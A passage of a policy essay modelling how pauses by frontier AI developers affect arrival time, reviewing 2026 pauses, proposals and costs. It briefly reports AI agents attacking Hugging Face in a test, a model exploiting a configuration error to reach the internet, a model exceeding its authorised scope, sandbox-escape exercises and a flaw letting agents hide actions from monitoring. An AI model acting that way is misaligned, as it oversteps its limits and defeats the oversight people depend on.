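The first developer to stop adds the least delay, so the value of its decision depends largely on whether it influences the others. A one-in-ten chance that three others would follow it permanently would raise the expected delay from 6 months to 15. But if the remaining four saw an opening and worked 25% faster, they would cancel the delay.

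The fifth developer has the strongest temptation to continue, because it would have no competitors. An agreement among all five would therefore need some way to check compliance. Full compliance would prevent arrival, but even if one developer cheated, the average wait would still be ten years, compared with two without an agreement.

Developers can also slow down without stopping. If all five worked at two-thirds of their normal pace, the average wait would grow from two years to three, and at half pace it would grow to four. With H = 0.5, gaining the "extra year or two" Amodei hopes for would take either a joint slowdown of that size or the permanent exit of developers with a third to a half of the total hazard. No single company in Epoch's table clearly has that large a share.

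Amodei wants a law that would cause such a slowdown. He proposes that developers wait 60–90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successor, with an exception for safety work. Suppose a generation of models takes six months and can't begin without help from the previous one. A 90-day wait would stretch each generation to nine months, which is the two-thirds pace. The real effect would be smaller, because research could continue during the wait.

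Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei thinks voluntary measures are not enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger the public. He would prefer blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than capping computing power, but he has not proposed specific thresholds.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring such limits by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A lower score means better prediction, and Pachocki wants developers to promise not to go below an agreed level until they have better ways to monitor what their models do. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) notes that developers' scores are hard to compare because they test on different data, and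 that neither the proposal nor press coverage of it described any other developer agreeing. A week after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked for shared limits of this kind. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

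Competition law may be another obstacle, because an agreement between rivals to slow down could count as a cartel. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A government-mandated slowdown would avoid that problem.

### The pauses of 2026

Several developers held something back during 2026, and it is tempting to treat the year as a trial of the replaceability claim.

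In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy that governs when it will hold back its models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) and Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026) report that the company dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This makes sense if developers are all heading toward the same technology and a pause by a company without a lead would not change when it arrives. But it overlooks the chance that other developers would pause too.

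By the summer, concern had spread among people who build the models. In July, 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. The same month, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). On 19 August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) described the frontier as "sort of paused", although the companies had no formal agreement.

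*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of Amodei's September essay. This is the best evidence from 2026 that one developer can influence the others. But endorsements are easy to make, and what the companies did afterwards is more informative.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. Reuters reported at the end of September that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Withholding a release keeps a model from customers and from rivals who would distil it, but it doesn't by itself stop the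 developer from using the model in its own research.

Google kept releasing models that same autumn. Freedom Bunker counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents. Anthropic also released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*, and at the end of that month it announced that it was delaying its next model's pretraining.

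Anthropic's delay was only a partial pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on capabilities to projects that included alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that Amodei expects them to recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time. He presented the measures as experiments and said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

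It is also unclear how much the pauses hurt the companies. OpenAI described its September pause as "a real competitive cost". Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay, by 5% in one report and 16% in another, though a broker recommended them and they joined a major index the same day. UA.News cites Semafor editor Reed Albergotti's view that slowing down suits the developers, because each new model costs more than the last and investors can more easily see a route to profit if spending eases. If he is right, some of what looks like restraint was partly good business, which makes it weaker evidence that developers will hold back when doing so would seriously hurt them.

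### Why these pauses test the claim weakly

A short pause changes the expected date very little, even if the developer is important. If a developer with share w of the hazard pauses for a time T that is short compared with the average wait, the expected delay is about w × T. A company with a fifth of the hazard that pauses for six weeks would delay the expected date by about eight days. Nobody could detect an eight-day change in an event that might happen next year or in ten years.

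For the same reason, rivals' releases during a pause are not evidence that the rivals replaced the paused developer. Google must have started most of the work on its October models before OpenAI stopped training in September. Those releases would look the same if OpenAI's pause had no effect on Google, slowed it slightly by giving it less to learn from, or encouraged it to hurry. Telling these apart would require knowing what Google had planned before the pause.

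The pauses were also too short to trigger the responses that matter most in the formula. Few investors would move billions of dollars, and few researchers would change employers, because a company stopped one kind of work for two weeks. Followers could still use the models already on sale. Testing the replaceability claim would require a leading developer to stay out long enough to show whether others would reach the level it had been aiming for. A year might be enough to learn something, though even then several developers would be changing their plans at once.

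The events are a little more informative about coordination. Fierce competitors publicly agreed within a day that they should slow down, yet by early December they had no common limit, and each still decided alone when to stop and restart. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. This is the circle of expectations described earlier, in which each developer continues because it expects the others to. A public statement of willingness to slow down weakens the circle slightly, but other companies can't rely on it unless someone checks it.

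### What a delay of months is worth

Some of the 2026 pauses produced useful security work within weeks. During its September pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments, and the agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed the flaws in its defences before it resumed training. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Anthropic says it has fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.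 These are the companies' own accounts, and they might have done some of this work without pausing.

Amodei argues that a pause is worth more at some times than at others. He thinks one in 2023 would have made little sense, because that year's models could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks in any significant way, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can, and he expects that within 6–12 months a swarm of badly aligned agents could be able to take over much of the internet. If danger is that close, a few months could decide whether defences are ready. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki thinks AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027" and doubts that safety research will keep up. Both men work for companies that would benefit if rivals slowed too. Whatever their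 motives, their argument depends on whether researchers can turn extra months into better safeguards, and evidence on that is still thin.

A delay has no value if nobody uses the extra time. It also does harm, because people who would benefit from advanced AI have to wait. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. The more someone expects AI to speed up medicine, the more deaths like this they have to count against each month of delay.

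Abstention might also do harm by changing who develops advanced AI first. Dace, in *The Lab Built to Slow AI Down*, reads Anthropic's writing on recursive self-improvement as a warning that if one company paused without a way to verify what others were doing, the least cautious developers could take the lead. Amodei says a company with a good reputation can also raise standards elsewhere. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in it. A company that left the field would lose this influence.

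Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to the front to set an example induces others to race. He points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still set an example from second place. This is a strong objection to the claim that a careful developer must lead, but it doesn't apply to the choice between taking part and leaving.

ChinaTalk argues that slowing down would not necessarily hand the lead to China. If American companies waited six more months to release new models, Chinese developers would have six fewer months of models to learn from, and the gap might stay much the same. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power is worth 13 months and each doubling is worth the same amount, halving American computing power would shorten the lead by only about three months. A slowdown by one country therefore looks safer than many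 people assume, as long as the estimates are roughly right and Chinese developers don't get many more chips.

Invented numbers can illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a careful developer accounts for a fifth of the hazard, and a rival's AI would be five percentage points more likely to cause a catastrophe than its own. If the careful developer leaves, it gives up a one in five chance of finishing first, which raises the overall risk by one point. At H = 0.5, its exit also adds six months on average, so leaving reduces the risk only if a year of extra preparation lowers it by more than two points. If rivals relied on the developer enough to stretch the delay to 13 months, preparation would need to lower the risk by only about one point a year. If they absorbed half of its capacity, the delay would shrink to under three months, and preparation would need to lower the risk by at least 4.5 points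 a year.
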